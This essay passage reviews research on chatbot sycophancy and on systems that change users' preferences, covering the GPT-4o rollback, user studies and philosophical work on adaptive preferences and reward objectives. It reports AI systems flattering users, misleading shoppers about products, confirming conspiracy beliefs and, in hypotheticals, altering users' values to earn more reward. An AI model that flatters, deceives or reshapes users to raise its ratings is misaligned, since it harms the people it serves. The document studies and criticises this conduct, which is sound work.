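On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model, as well as flattering users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

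OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI rewards its models during training for several things, including correct answers, safe answers and answers that users like, and its second account says the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the shift was probably larger because users tend to like agreeable answers. But the update also changed how the model handled memory and recent information, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The clicks probably contributed, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

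Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the model. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, so it relied on the users' response and released the update. It later said this had been the wrong decision. A company that never trained on ratings could still select for agreeableness by using users' approval to decide which models to release.

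OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and would block a release over bad behaviour even if users liked the model. It also said it was revising how it uses feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. OpenAI did not commit in either account to giving up ratings as a training signal. Long-term satisfaction is still a subjective target, though optimised over a longer period.

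The episode is evidence that training on user approval can make a deployed chatbot more sycophantic, but neither account reports any measurement of whether users' beliefs, moods or wants changed.

### Satisfied until the television arrives

A shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on sale has it. A chatbot tells her that two of them do. She is pleased with the service until she takes one home and finds that it doesn't have 8K.

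*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used examples like this to compare two ways of training the same model. One chatbot learned from ratings that simulated customers gave at the end of the conversation. The other learned from "hindsight" ratings, which they gave after finding out whether the product met their needs. The researchers also scored each outcome. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something unsuitable scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid, so a customer who spent $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8.

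When the researchers trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, simulated satisfaction rose steadily while the average purchase score fell below zero, meaning customers would have done better to buy nothing. They then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 real people, each with a set requirement to meet.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
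| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned items | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots when they finished talking. The honest one served people far better, but a company that asked for ratings at that moment would have no reason to prefer it.

This is good evidence that training on immediate approval can cause harm, because the chatbots differed only in the ratings they had learned from. A language model supplied those ratings, so it is not direct evidence about training on human ones. But the chatbot gave customers false beliefs about the products rather than changing what they wanted, and they discovered the truth when they learned what they had bought. If it had instead persuaded the shopper that she didn't need 8K, she would not have been disappointed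 in hindsight.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Someone who asks a chatbot whether she treated a friend badly may never learn that its answer was wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how 11 leading models respond to requests for personal advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The test included 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

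The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply about it. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their past in an eight-turn chat. Participants were randomly assigned replies that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. The table shows how much the endorsing replies changed people's answers on seven-point scales, compared with the disapproving ones.

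| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, with warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, and their willingness to make amends fell by about 10%. Across the three experiments, participants still rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the live chats, they also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

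In these experiments, one conversation changed what users believed about a conflict and what they intended to do about it. But Cheng and colleagues measured this straight after the conversation, so we don't know how long the change lasted. They also didn't include a neutral chatbot for comparison, so the sycophantic replies may have made people more self-righteous, or the disapproving ones may have made them more apologetic.

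Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did make a comparison with a neutral chatbot. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Those outcomes differ from willingness to apologise, so this is not a failed replication. But it gives some reason to suspect that disapproval accounted for part of the earlier effect. (The two teams overlap, so neither study is an independent check on the other.)

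Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted a reply less when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but it influenced their judgment just as much. A warning about sycophancy might work better. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes simulated users who update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Those who allowed for the chance that the chatbot was sycophantic were much less likely to spiral into false beliefs, but some still did.

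### When friends compare badly

The main experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Some talked about personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a control group used no chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (an average of 5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7, or 0.20 standard deviations), though they spent just as much time with other people.

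Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot had raised the standard by which people judged their friends. Participants in the neutral group felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by an average of 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points. This narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on social satisfaction, though this kind of analysis can't prove causation.

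If they are right, the chatbot makes people expect more of their friends and so find them disappointing, which is the reverse of raising satisfaction by lowering expectations. A company that asked users only about the chatbot would see high ratings and miss this disappointment. But the effect is small, and the researchers had decided in advance to treat social satisfaction as an exploratory measure.

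The sycophantic chatbot also reduced the gap between people's inclination to ask friends and family for advice and their inclination to ask the chatbot, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral group. People who used the sycophantic chatbot didn't feel better understood by other people or become more willing to admit that they might be wrong.

In another experiment by the same team, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

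Some users dislike flattery, and others have reasons to value it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 Reddit posts and their comments. Some users complained that praise wasted their time, and one tested ChatGPT with bad business ideas to see whether it would object. Others dealing with trauma or isolation looked for affirmation and found it helpful. The researchers searched for posts about flattery and similar topics, so the sample can't show how common either attitude is.

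### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

In the month-long British trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm, relationship-seeking chatbots were more engaging than cold ones at first, but their lead shrank and they did not measurably benefit health. Attachment to them did not fade in the same way. When participants rated each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended, those with warm chatbots scored 6 points higher on a 100-point scale, and the difference grew over the month. Meanwhile, participants came to feel less understood by their chatbots, especially the warm ones.

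The trial also found what looks like a preference shift, which is the most direct evidence in these studies that a chatbot's manner can alter what people want. After four weeks, people with warm chatbots scored 5.8 points higher than those with cold ones on desire for future AI companionship, allowing for their initial answers. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had only one conversation, and warmth made no detectable difference to this desire a month later. So the change seems to need repeated use.

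Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, and the two can diverge, most severely in addiction. About 23% of participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. Some people's ratings will drift in opposite directions by chance, so the difference between groups is more informative than the overall percentage. For every 23 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed this pattern. When people also discussed emotional topics, it was one extra person in every 11.

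The sadness measure also needs some caution because most of the increase came in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose daily access. They may have grown more attached throughout the month, or they may have been reacting to the ending. Kirk and colleagues also let participants say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time. After a month, 44% of participants did so, and participants in this trial were twice as likely to say goodbye as people who had talked to a chatbot only once. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the longer or shorter trial.

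A moderately warm chatbot had the strongest effects on attachment, and the warmest version put some people off. Warm chatbots left people in a slightly better mood after each conversation, but that benefit shrank over the month.

People who choose companion chatbots for themselves may differ from volunteers in a trial. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicts lower well-being through reduced contact with people. But among those who kept using their chatbots, the direct link between earlier intensity of use and later well-being was close to zero (−0.02, 95% CI −0.13 to 0.09). The evidence is observational, so it can't show whether chatbots reduce human contact or people with less human contact turn to chatbots.

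### What Claude's users rated highly

In the trials, researchers controlled what the chatbot did. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary use, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. (The two lead authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.) The study used Claude models to classify the conversations and checked a sample of the results against human judgments.

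They looked for three ways a conversation might "disempower" a user. It could distort her beliefs about reality, replace her own value judgments with the chatbot's, or lead her to act against her values. The researchers mostly measured the potential for these effects, since a transcript rarely shows what someone values or does afterwards. In one pattern, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that they were victims of elaborate plots. In another, it wrote users' romantic messages word for word.

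Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe type, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% (roughly 720 conversations in this sample), and signs that a user had acted against their values appeared in 0.018% (roughly 270). These figures probably miss many cases, because users who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

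Sharma and colleagues then examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Conversations with signs that users had adopted false beliefs also scored above average. But conversations with signs that users had acted against their values or accepted judgments that weren't their own scored well below average. Those signs often included expressions of regret.

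User ratings can provide some protection against changes that people notice and dislike, but little against changes that also alter their judgment of the result. A user who regrets sending a message that Claude wrote can give it a low rating, but one who has come to believe in a plot against her has no reason to complain and may be grateful.

The comparison does not show that users liked these conversations because of the harmful content. They rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. People who click a rating button may also differ from those who don't.

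### How much of this comes from training?

The experiments that found changes in real people did not involve training a model on those people's approval. Cheng et al. and Ibrahim et al. set up their chatbots to be sycophantic, and Kirk et al. made theirs warm. The studies that did involve training on approval have other limitations.

| Evidence | Did approval shape the model? | Did users prefer the result? | Did users change? |
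| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Williams and colleagues | Yes, in simulation | Yes, in simulation | Simulated users took more risky steps |
| GPT-4o update | Probably, along with other changes | Yes, in early tests | No measurement |
| Liang and colleagues | Yes, through simulated ratings | Until they learned the outcome | Only their beliefs about products |
| Cheng and colleagues | Not tested | Yes | Judgments and intentions, straight afterwards |
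| Ibrahim and colleagues | Not tested | Yes, a small majority | Social satisfaction and advice-seeking, over three weeks |
| Kirk and colleagues | Not tested | Yes, but less over time | Attachment and desire for companionship, over four weeks |
| Sharma and colleagues | Partly tested | Higher ratings than average | Signs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations |

To connect the two groups of studies, researchers would have to show that training on approval makes commercial chatbots sycophantic or warm. There is circumstantial evidence. Kirk and colleagues compared 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale, but developers changed many other things in those years. Models might also pick up flattery from the human writing they are trained on before anyone rates their replies. Williams and colleagues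 say it is unclear how much of the sycophancy in existing models comes from that earlier stage.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a similar gap in research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers still lack a full account of how people's comparisons of responses produce a biased reward model, and how that model then produces a sycophantic chatbot.

Sharma and colleagues tested part of this chain. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a reward model to choose the best reply from increasingly large sets. If the reward model favoured disempowering replies, their share among the chosen replies should have grown with the size of the set. It barely changed. Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, which may explain why its scores did not show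 the preference apparent in users' ratings. But choosing replies by those scores did not make disempowering ones much rarer either.

Even if training on approval makes chatbots warmer, a change in users reinforces that training only if it raises the particular score used in training. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's ratings of warm chatbots fell slightly with each session while their desire for AI companionship grew. If a chatbot had been trained on ratings after each conversation, its reward would have fallen slightly. Training on return visits might have produced a higher reward, but the trial couldn't test this because participants had agreed to come back every weekday.

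## If the changed user really is satisfied, what has gone wrong?

Imagine a man who talks to a companion chatbot every evening for a year. At the start he wanted a partner and more friends, and he rated his life 5 out of 10. By the end he no longer wants either. He enjoys his evenings and rates his life 8, and an 8 means the same to him as it did at the start. Apart from the hours he spends with the chatbot, his circumstances haven't changed.

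Anyone who believes welfare is satisfaction with one's life has to say the changed user is better off. The company trained its chatbot to raise his satisfaction, and his satisfaction rose. A critic can point out that he is still single and has no more friends than before, but those facts count against his life only if they matter regardless of his attitude to them, which is what the two sides disagree about.

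People often approve of changing the person instead of the world. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus advised his students to want things to happen as they do happen. If a therapist helps a patient stop blaming herself for her divorce, people can still consider the therapy a success even though she remains divorced. A music teacher gives pupils a love of Bach that most of them would never have developed alone.

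The hard case is a user whose contentment is real, lasts, and doesn't depend on a mistake. The challenge doesn't apply when a score rises only because reporting standards or the mix of users has changed, since no theory counts that as a gain. It also doesn't apply to the television shopper, whose satisfaction with her chatbot rested on a false belief.

### The fox and the grapes

In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox can't reach some ripe grapes and decides that they are too green to eat. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (2016, first published in 1983) calls a preference formed this way an adaptive preference. He uses the fox to raise a problem for utilitarians, who judge policies by the welfare they produce. If welfare is the satisfaction of wants, keeping the fox away from the grapes doesn't reduce his welfare, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is sure he won't get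 any, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping him away from them.

A further problem, raised in the preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes*, is that if people could adapt to anything, they would be satisfied whatever a government did, so their satisfaction would give it no guidance. Likewise, if a learning system's users ended up at 8 out of 10 however it treated them, their ratings could not help it distinguish good treatment from bad.

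Elster's question is about justice and social choice. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum also use adaptation to argue that satisfaction is a poor guide to how well a person's life is going. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If well-being is satisfaction, two people who are equally satisfied are equally well off.
2. People with very poor options often adapt to them, and some become as satisfied as people with good options.
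3. Those people are not as well off as the people with good options.
4. So well-being is not just satisfaction.

Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes women near Mahabubnagar, in southern India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this and did not think of themselves as malnourished. After a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation, they became much more discontented and began asking local officials for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. A system rewarded for the women's satisfaction would have lost reward by introducing the programme, at least until the water arrived.

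The programme changed the women too, and Nussbaum approves of it. So neither she nor anyone who shares her view of the case can be objecting to influence itself.

The second premise is harder to establish than it looks. Sen cites a survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5% of widowers near Calcutta but only 2.5% of widows described their health as poor or indifferent. Society treated widows so badly that they are unlikely to have been healthier. But perhaps they felt just as ill as the widowers and had a different idea of what counts as poor health. If so, a life-satisfaction theorist could say that they were never as satisfied as the survey suggested.

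Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. It seems obvious when the person is malnourished, but less obvious for the man with the chatbot, who is healthy and comfortable. Some people will think it arrogant to tell him that his life is worse than he believes.

### Is adaptation really the trouble?

Elster's fox changed his mind without deciding to. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that adaptation in Elster's sense happens unconsciously, as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. A Stoic, by contrast, trains herself to want less and knows why. Near the start of his chapter, Elster includes the prayer used by Alcoholics Anonymous, and the fox has the serenity it asks for about what one cannot change, but not the courage to change what one can or the wisdom to know the difference.

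That suggests one answer to the challenge. Stoics and therapy patients take part in changing themselves, and they usually aim to accept things that nobody can change. The man could probably have made friends, so his chatbot was not helping him accept something inevitable. But this can't be the whole answer, because plenty of harmless tastes also form without anyone noticing, as when a child who grows up by the sea comes to like fish.

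Dale Dorsey argued in the *Journal of the American Philosophical Association* in 2017 that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are troubling, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. He takes no position on whether the examples are troubling. Two cases show the appeal of his view. A boy who is too short for professional basketball may give up the dream and come to love coaching, and his adaptation seems entirely healthy. In the other case, two women are content in marriages where the husband controls all the money, but one used to want independence and gave up hope, while the other never wanted it. If the first woman's dependence is bad for her, the second woman's seems bad for her too, though she has not adapted to anything.

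A critic could reply that the second woman's life would trouble us less if she had turned down good alternatives. Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, develops a similar account, which sets requirements on the options a person had rather than on the one she ends up preferring. This lets a critic object to the injustice of someone's situation without calling her judgment defective. Applied to a recommender, the account would direct attention to what the user could still find and choose, without requiring a company to decide whether her new tastes were good.

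In a 2017 paper on whether adaptive preferences must be bad for the people who have them, Terlazzo argued that something a person has adapted to prefer can become better for her than the alternatives, because she has changed. But the change may still be objectionable from the standpoint of her earlier self, who might have done better to change in a different way.

An example with invented numbers shows that the two claims are consistent, though they sound contradictory. Suppose a young woman can either settle into the domestic role her family expects or train as a nurse. Either course will change what she cares about. The table gives her welfare in each kind of life, depending on which change she has gone through.

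| | Life at home | Life as a nurse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After settling into the domestic role | 6 | 4 |
| After training as a nurse | 3 | 8 |

Once she has settled at home, that life really is better for her, and pushing her into nursing would lower her welfare from 6 to 4. But at the start she faced a choice between a future worth 6 and a future worth 8. She can be right to stay where she is and also right to wish that she had trained. (The comparison assumes that 6 for one version of her is worth less than 8 for the other, an assumption as disputed here as it was for the two versions of Bob.)

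Terlazzo argues that both of her claims hold on all the most widely defended theories of well-being. If so, even someone who believes welfare is satisfaction can't defend the chatbot just by pointing to the man's 8. If help with meeting people would have led him to a 9, the company steered him towards the worse of two futures.

But this objection no longer applies when adapting gives the most satisfaction. In the earlier worked example, the system got the highest reported satisfaction by lowering the user's expectations. If that report is accurate, a life-satisfaction theorist has to either approve of lowering her expectations or say that some satisfaction doesn't count.

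### Satisfaction that is informed and autonomous

The philosopher L. W. Sumner takes the second course in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). He is a subjectivist, so he thinks a person's welfare depends on her own attitudes, but he accepts that deceived and indoctrinated people can be satisfied with lives that are not going well. He therefore argues that welfare consists in *authentic* happiness, which requires a person's satisfaction with her life to be informed and autonomous.

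A person is informed if she isn't missing any fact that would change how satisfied she is. A wife who is happy because she wrongly believes her husband is faithful fails this condition, unless learning the truth wouldn't bother her. A person is autonomous if she judges her life by her own standards, and those standards did not come from manipulation, indoctrination or similar conditioning. Sumner can therefore agree that the contentment of Nussbaum's women was weak evidence of their welfare, without claiming that clean water is good for people whatever they think of it.

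Suppose the man with the chatbot now learns everything. The company trained the chatbot on return visits, and it gently discouraged his plans to see people because he returned more often when he stayed at home. He thinks about this and says he is glad. He says that chasing friends was making him miserable and that the chatbot did him a favour.

He passes the first condition, because knowing the facts doesn't change his satisfaction. The second is much harder to apply. If his approval were enough to make his new standards his own, any influence strong enough to make people approve of it would pass. Bob, once converted, would happily approve of his conversion. But if later approval never counted, we would have to disregard Diana's gratitude for being nudged off the couch and a pianist's gratitude for the lessons she hated as a child.

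Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and he distinguishes worthy from unworthy ones by the person's own appraisal of them. That test works well for the fox, who changed without outside help, but less well when somebody else may have influenced the appraisal along with the preference.

A different approach looks at how the preference developed. The philosopher John Christman has proposed that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had. On this view, the question is whether the man would have objected if he had noticed the chatbot discouraging a dinner with friends, even if he approves now. But he might have objected in the first month and not in the tenth, so the test has to specify a time, and choosing an early one favours his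 earlier preferences.

It seems most sensible to treat his approval as evidence and ask how much the chatbot has altered his judgment. His approval deserves a good deal of weight if he can still describe fairly what he gave up, and still prefers his new life after a month among friends and away from the chatbot. It deserves little if the chatbot has also taught him that people who criticise it are jealous. Sumner thinks a person's assessment of her own life should stand unless there is some reason to doubt it. An incentive to change the person making the assessment is such a reason, though it doesn't prove the assessment wrong.

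### Wants that production creates

Economists argued about much of this in the 1950s and 1960s, but about advertisers rather than chatbots. In "The Dependence Effect", a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) attacked the idea that rich countries must keep producing more because people keep wanting more. He pointed out that production itself creates many of those wants, which he called the dependence effect. It does so passively, when people see what their neighbours have bought, and actively, through advertising.

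Galbraith imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts or kitchenware. If the demons come on their own, it makes sense to find him the shirts. But if he breeds the demons himself, and each new shirt excites them further, he might do better with fewer demons. Galbraith also described a campaigner who begs for more hospital beds without noticing that the town doctor is running people over to keep the beds full.

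Galbraith thought that wants which advertisers can create are not very urgent, since nobody has to be told that he is hungry. He also concluded, more cautiously, that economists can no longer assume that higher production brings more welfare, because it may simply come with more wants to satisfy.

Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, replied that the first conclusion does not follow. Hayek accepted that most wants are learned, with the innate ones probably limited to food, shelter and sex, but argued that if learned wants were unimportant, almost all of human culture would be too. Nobody felt a need for novels before novels existed. Schools use writers' work to try to give children a taste for literature, and hardly anyone thinks this makes the taste worthless.

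Hayek is surely right that a want can matter even though its supplier created it, so we can't condemn a recommender just because it gave a user a new interest. But much of the cautious conclusion still holds, because creating a want and then satisfying it does not always leave a person better off. A reader who has come to love Jane Austen is better off than if she had never cared about novels. The doctor's patients need their beds, but they would have been better off if he had not run them over. The same is true of Parfit's imaginary drug user. To credit a company for satisfying a want that it created, we have to compare how well off the person is with the want satisfied to how well off she would be if she had never had it.

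Hayek also conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He thought no producer could, because each is only one influence among many. Rivals advertise too, consumers can choose between them, and even someone exposed to a single producer would soon be influenced more by the example of other people.

The experiments on recommenders don't suggest that recommenders determine what people want. But the protections that Hayek relied on may be weaker online than in a shop. A social media feed selects which other people a user hears from, so their example is no longer independent of the producer. A companion chatbot talks to its user in private, where rivals and friends can't easily dispute what it says.

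### Judging by the old tastes and the new

If advertising changes what people want, economists need to decide which preferences to judge the result by. Dixit and Norman (1976), in *Advertising and Welfare*, judged it by both the tastes people had before the advertising and the tastes they had after it, and found that the market produces too much advertising by either standard.

A numerical example shows how both standards can agree. Suppose a customer buys 20 − *P* kilos of tea a year when the price is £*P* per kilo, and each kilo costs the only tea company £4 to supply. The company makes the most profit by charging £12 and selling 8 kilos. It then spends £16 on advertising that makes her want tea more, so she buys 22 − *P* kilos. The company raises the price to £13 and sells 9 kilos. The customer's gain is the most she would be willing to pay for her tea, minus what she pays.

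| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company's profit, after paying for advertising | £64 | £65 | +£1 |
| Customer's gain, judged by her old tastes | £32 | £22.50 | −£9.50 |
| Customer's gain, judged by her new tastes | £48 | £40.50 | −£7.50 |
| Customer's gain, judged by her tastes at the time | £32 | £40.50 | +£8.50 |

By either fixed standard, she loses much more than the company gains. Most of the loss comes from paying £1 more for each of the 8 kilos she was already buying. By her new tastes, the ninth kilo is worth only 50p more than she pays for it.

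The last row compares how well her old purchases suited her old tastes with how well her new purchases suit her new ones. This change of standard makes a loss look like a gain. A company makes the same comparison when it asks users each year how satisfied they are and treats an increase as success.

Some economists think that the last row can be the right one. If she learned from the advertising that the tea was better than she had realised, or if she values the prestige of a famous brand, then every cup may be worth more to her than before. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether her new enthusiasm is a benefit or only a change in the standard used to measure benefits.

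Shapiro (1980), in a comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, showed that the analysis fails when there is more than one consumer. Dixit and Norman assumed that before the advertising, the product was already going to the people who would value it most afterwards. If it wasn't, advertising can move the product towards those people, a gain that Dixit and Norman ignored. Their result also applies only to advertising that raises the price, and not all advertising does.

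The method is still useful beyond advertising, because using any fixed standard keeps a change of standards from looking like progress. Leaving aside his hours with the chatbot, the lonely man's circumstances are the same as a year ago, so they have not improved by the standard of either his old wants or his new ones. The whole rise from 5 to 8 comes from the switch between standards. That doesn't prove that the switch did him no good, but the company can't take credit for improving his circumstances.

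Steedman (2011), in *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics*, describes a model in which the standards agree especially clearly. One trader uses some of his goods to make another trader want what he sells. He ends up with more of both goods in the economy, and the other trader ends up with less of both. She is worse off by her old tastes, by her new ones, and by the tastes of anyone who prefers more goods to fewer.

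But the standards can also conflict, as they do for Bob. Steedman considers someone whose new preferences are well informed and whose old ones were not. One outcome might be slightly better by her new preferences and far worse by her old ones, and he sees no obvious rule for combining the two evaluations. Computer scientists have proposed formal objectives for choosing between earlier and later selves. Steedman argues that it also matters how the new preferences came about, even when the two evaluations agree.

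### Method, purpose, irreversibility and result

An induced change could be wrong because of how or why the system made it, because the user can't undo it, or because of what it leaves her with. People with different theories of well-being can object on different grounds.

| Possible fault | Hedonists and life-satisfaction theorists | Desire theorists | Sumner | Objective-list theorists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
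| Method | Only if it leaves her less happy or satisfied | If she wants not to be manipulated | Yes, if it makes her satisfaction uninformed or not autonomous | If knowledge or autonomy is on the list |
| Purpose | No | Only if she cares about it | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| Irreversibility | If changing again would make her happier or more satisfied | If she wants to be able to change her mind | If it stops her from reflecting on her standards | If autonomy is on the list |
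| Result | If another course would have left her happier or more satisfied | If it frustrates desires that count | If her authentic satisfaction is lower than it could have been | Yes, if she has less of the goods on the list |

The usual objection to the method is that it is manipulative. Steedman distinguishes telling people true things about a product from trying to change their deeper values, and notes that the two may differ ethically even if they have the same effect on what people buy. He discusses an argument by the philosopher Roger Crisp that many people strongly desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason. On a desire theory, covert manipulation would frustrate this desire even if the person never found out. Crisp also argues that persuasive advertising can wrong people by treating them only as a means. This moral objection could be sound even if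 the advertising left everyone better off.

Purpose is different, because the reason for influencing someone needn't affect their life. Steedman asks whether it matters that a seller gives buyers correct information only out of self-interest, and it is hard to see how this makes the buyers worse off. But purpose does affect how much trust a change deserves. A good therapist chooses changes because they will help the patient. A system trained on return visits favours whatever changes bring people back, and those changes will help people only by luck or if the target was well chosen.

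Irreversibility matters most when a change might be a mistake and also makes the mistake harder to discover. Someone who has become keen on chess can get bored with it and stop, but learning to distrust every outside source would take away her usual means of finding out that she was misled. Irreversibility can't be a fault on its own, since nobody can unlearn how to read and few people would want to.

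Objective-list theorists have the most direct objection, which is that the lonely man lacks friendship and his contentment doesn't make up for it. But they then have to explain how friendship can be good for someone who is indifferent to it. Subjectivists have to show either that some other course would have satisfied him more or that his satisfaction is flawed.

These considerations also help explain why people judge Bob and Diana differently even though their scores are identical. Suppose Diana installed the trainer herself because she wanted to exercise more. She knows it will nudge her, she can delete it tomorrow, and the exercise is good for her health. Bob didn't ask to be changed, and his new beliefs are false and give him reasons to ignore anyone who corrects him. If the trainer worked by making Diana ashamed of her body, or kept her exercising through an injury because that raised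 its usage figures, her gratitude would be no more reassuring than Bob's.

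## Can a subjective target be repaired?

Carroll and colleagues open their 2024 paper on changing preferences with a hypothetical user, Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She then tells it, some time later, to forget what she said and order her fast food. The assistant has to overrule either the earlier Alice or the present one. A company that rewards its system for satisfying the user has to decide which version of the user the system should satisfy.

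The paper compares eight objectives that make this decision differently. Most of them add up one score for each step, as real-time reward does, but they differ in the judge, meaning the version of the user whose scores are added. Two test cases are Bob, the potential conspiracy theorist, and Derek, whose story Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to start. Once he is living as a poet, he will dislike it. The table shows what the best policy under each objective does with each man, assuming Bob starts with his natural views.

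| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | The user at each step | Converts him, given three steps or more | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | The user at the next step only | Leaves him alone | May make him a poet |
| Final | The user at the end | Converts him | Makes him a poet until the last step |
| Initial | The user at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
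| Natural-shift | The user as he would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Constrained | The user at each step, but the system may not alter how his preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged | One version that the designers choose | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version that the system could bring about | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

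Only the constrained objective and ParetoUD ("Pareto efficient and unambiguously desirable") are sure to leave both men alone. But Diana's scores are identical to Bob's, so any objective that uses only scores and leaves Bob alone will also leave Diana on the couch.

### The user now, or the user at the end

As Bob's case showed, a system trained on real-time reward can gain by making its user easier to please. The myopic objective removes that incentive by considering only the next step. It still permits clickbait, and a system using it can't plan anything that starts badly and ends well, such as a language course with a dull first week. It also doesn't help if someone else has already converted Bob to conspiracy theories. He then scores them at 100, so a myopic system keeps supplying them.

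Final reward lets the user judge the whole interaction by the values she holds at the end. People's judgement often improves with time, and judging in hindsight worked well for the television shoppers. But if the system can change the user's values, it can shape the judgement that determines its reward. Under real-time reward, converting Bob yields more reward than inaction only from the third step. Under final reward, it does so from the first, because a single conspiracy video converts him and he then scores that video at 100, whereas with his natural values he would have scored inaction at 10.

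Carroll and colleagues argue that standard chatbot training on human feedback resembles final reward, because people compare replies after reading them. A chatbot can get a better rating by persuading the reader through flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving things out.

### Derek and the user at the start

Derek's case shows that a system may change a user's opinions even when it is judged only by the views she held before using it. That standard may seem the safest, because the system should have nothing to gain by changing opinions that don't count.

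In the paper, unhappy Derek scores his life as a poet at −10 a step. The other figures here are invented. Suppose ambitious Derek scores the same life at +10 a step, and both versions score a step without poetry at 0.

| | Ambitious Derek's total | Total as he lives through it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten steps as a poet | 100 | −100 |
| Ten steps without poetry | 0 | 0 |

Initial reward uses the first column of figures, so the system makes Derek a poet and keeps him at it. Living the life he wanted turns him into someone who hates it. This change neither raises nor lowers the system's reward, because his later scores don't count.

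A desire theorist could defend this result by saying that Derek wanted to be a poet whether or not it made him happy, and that his assistant gave him what he wanted most. Carroll and colleagues find it hard to approve of a system that keeps someone permanently unhappy for the sake of a goal he has given up.

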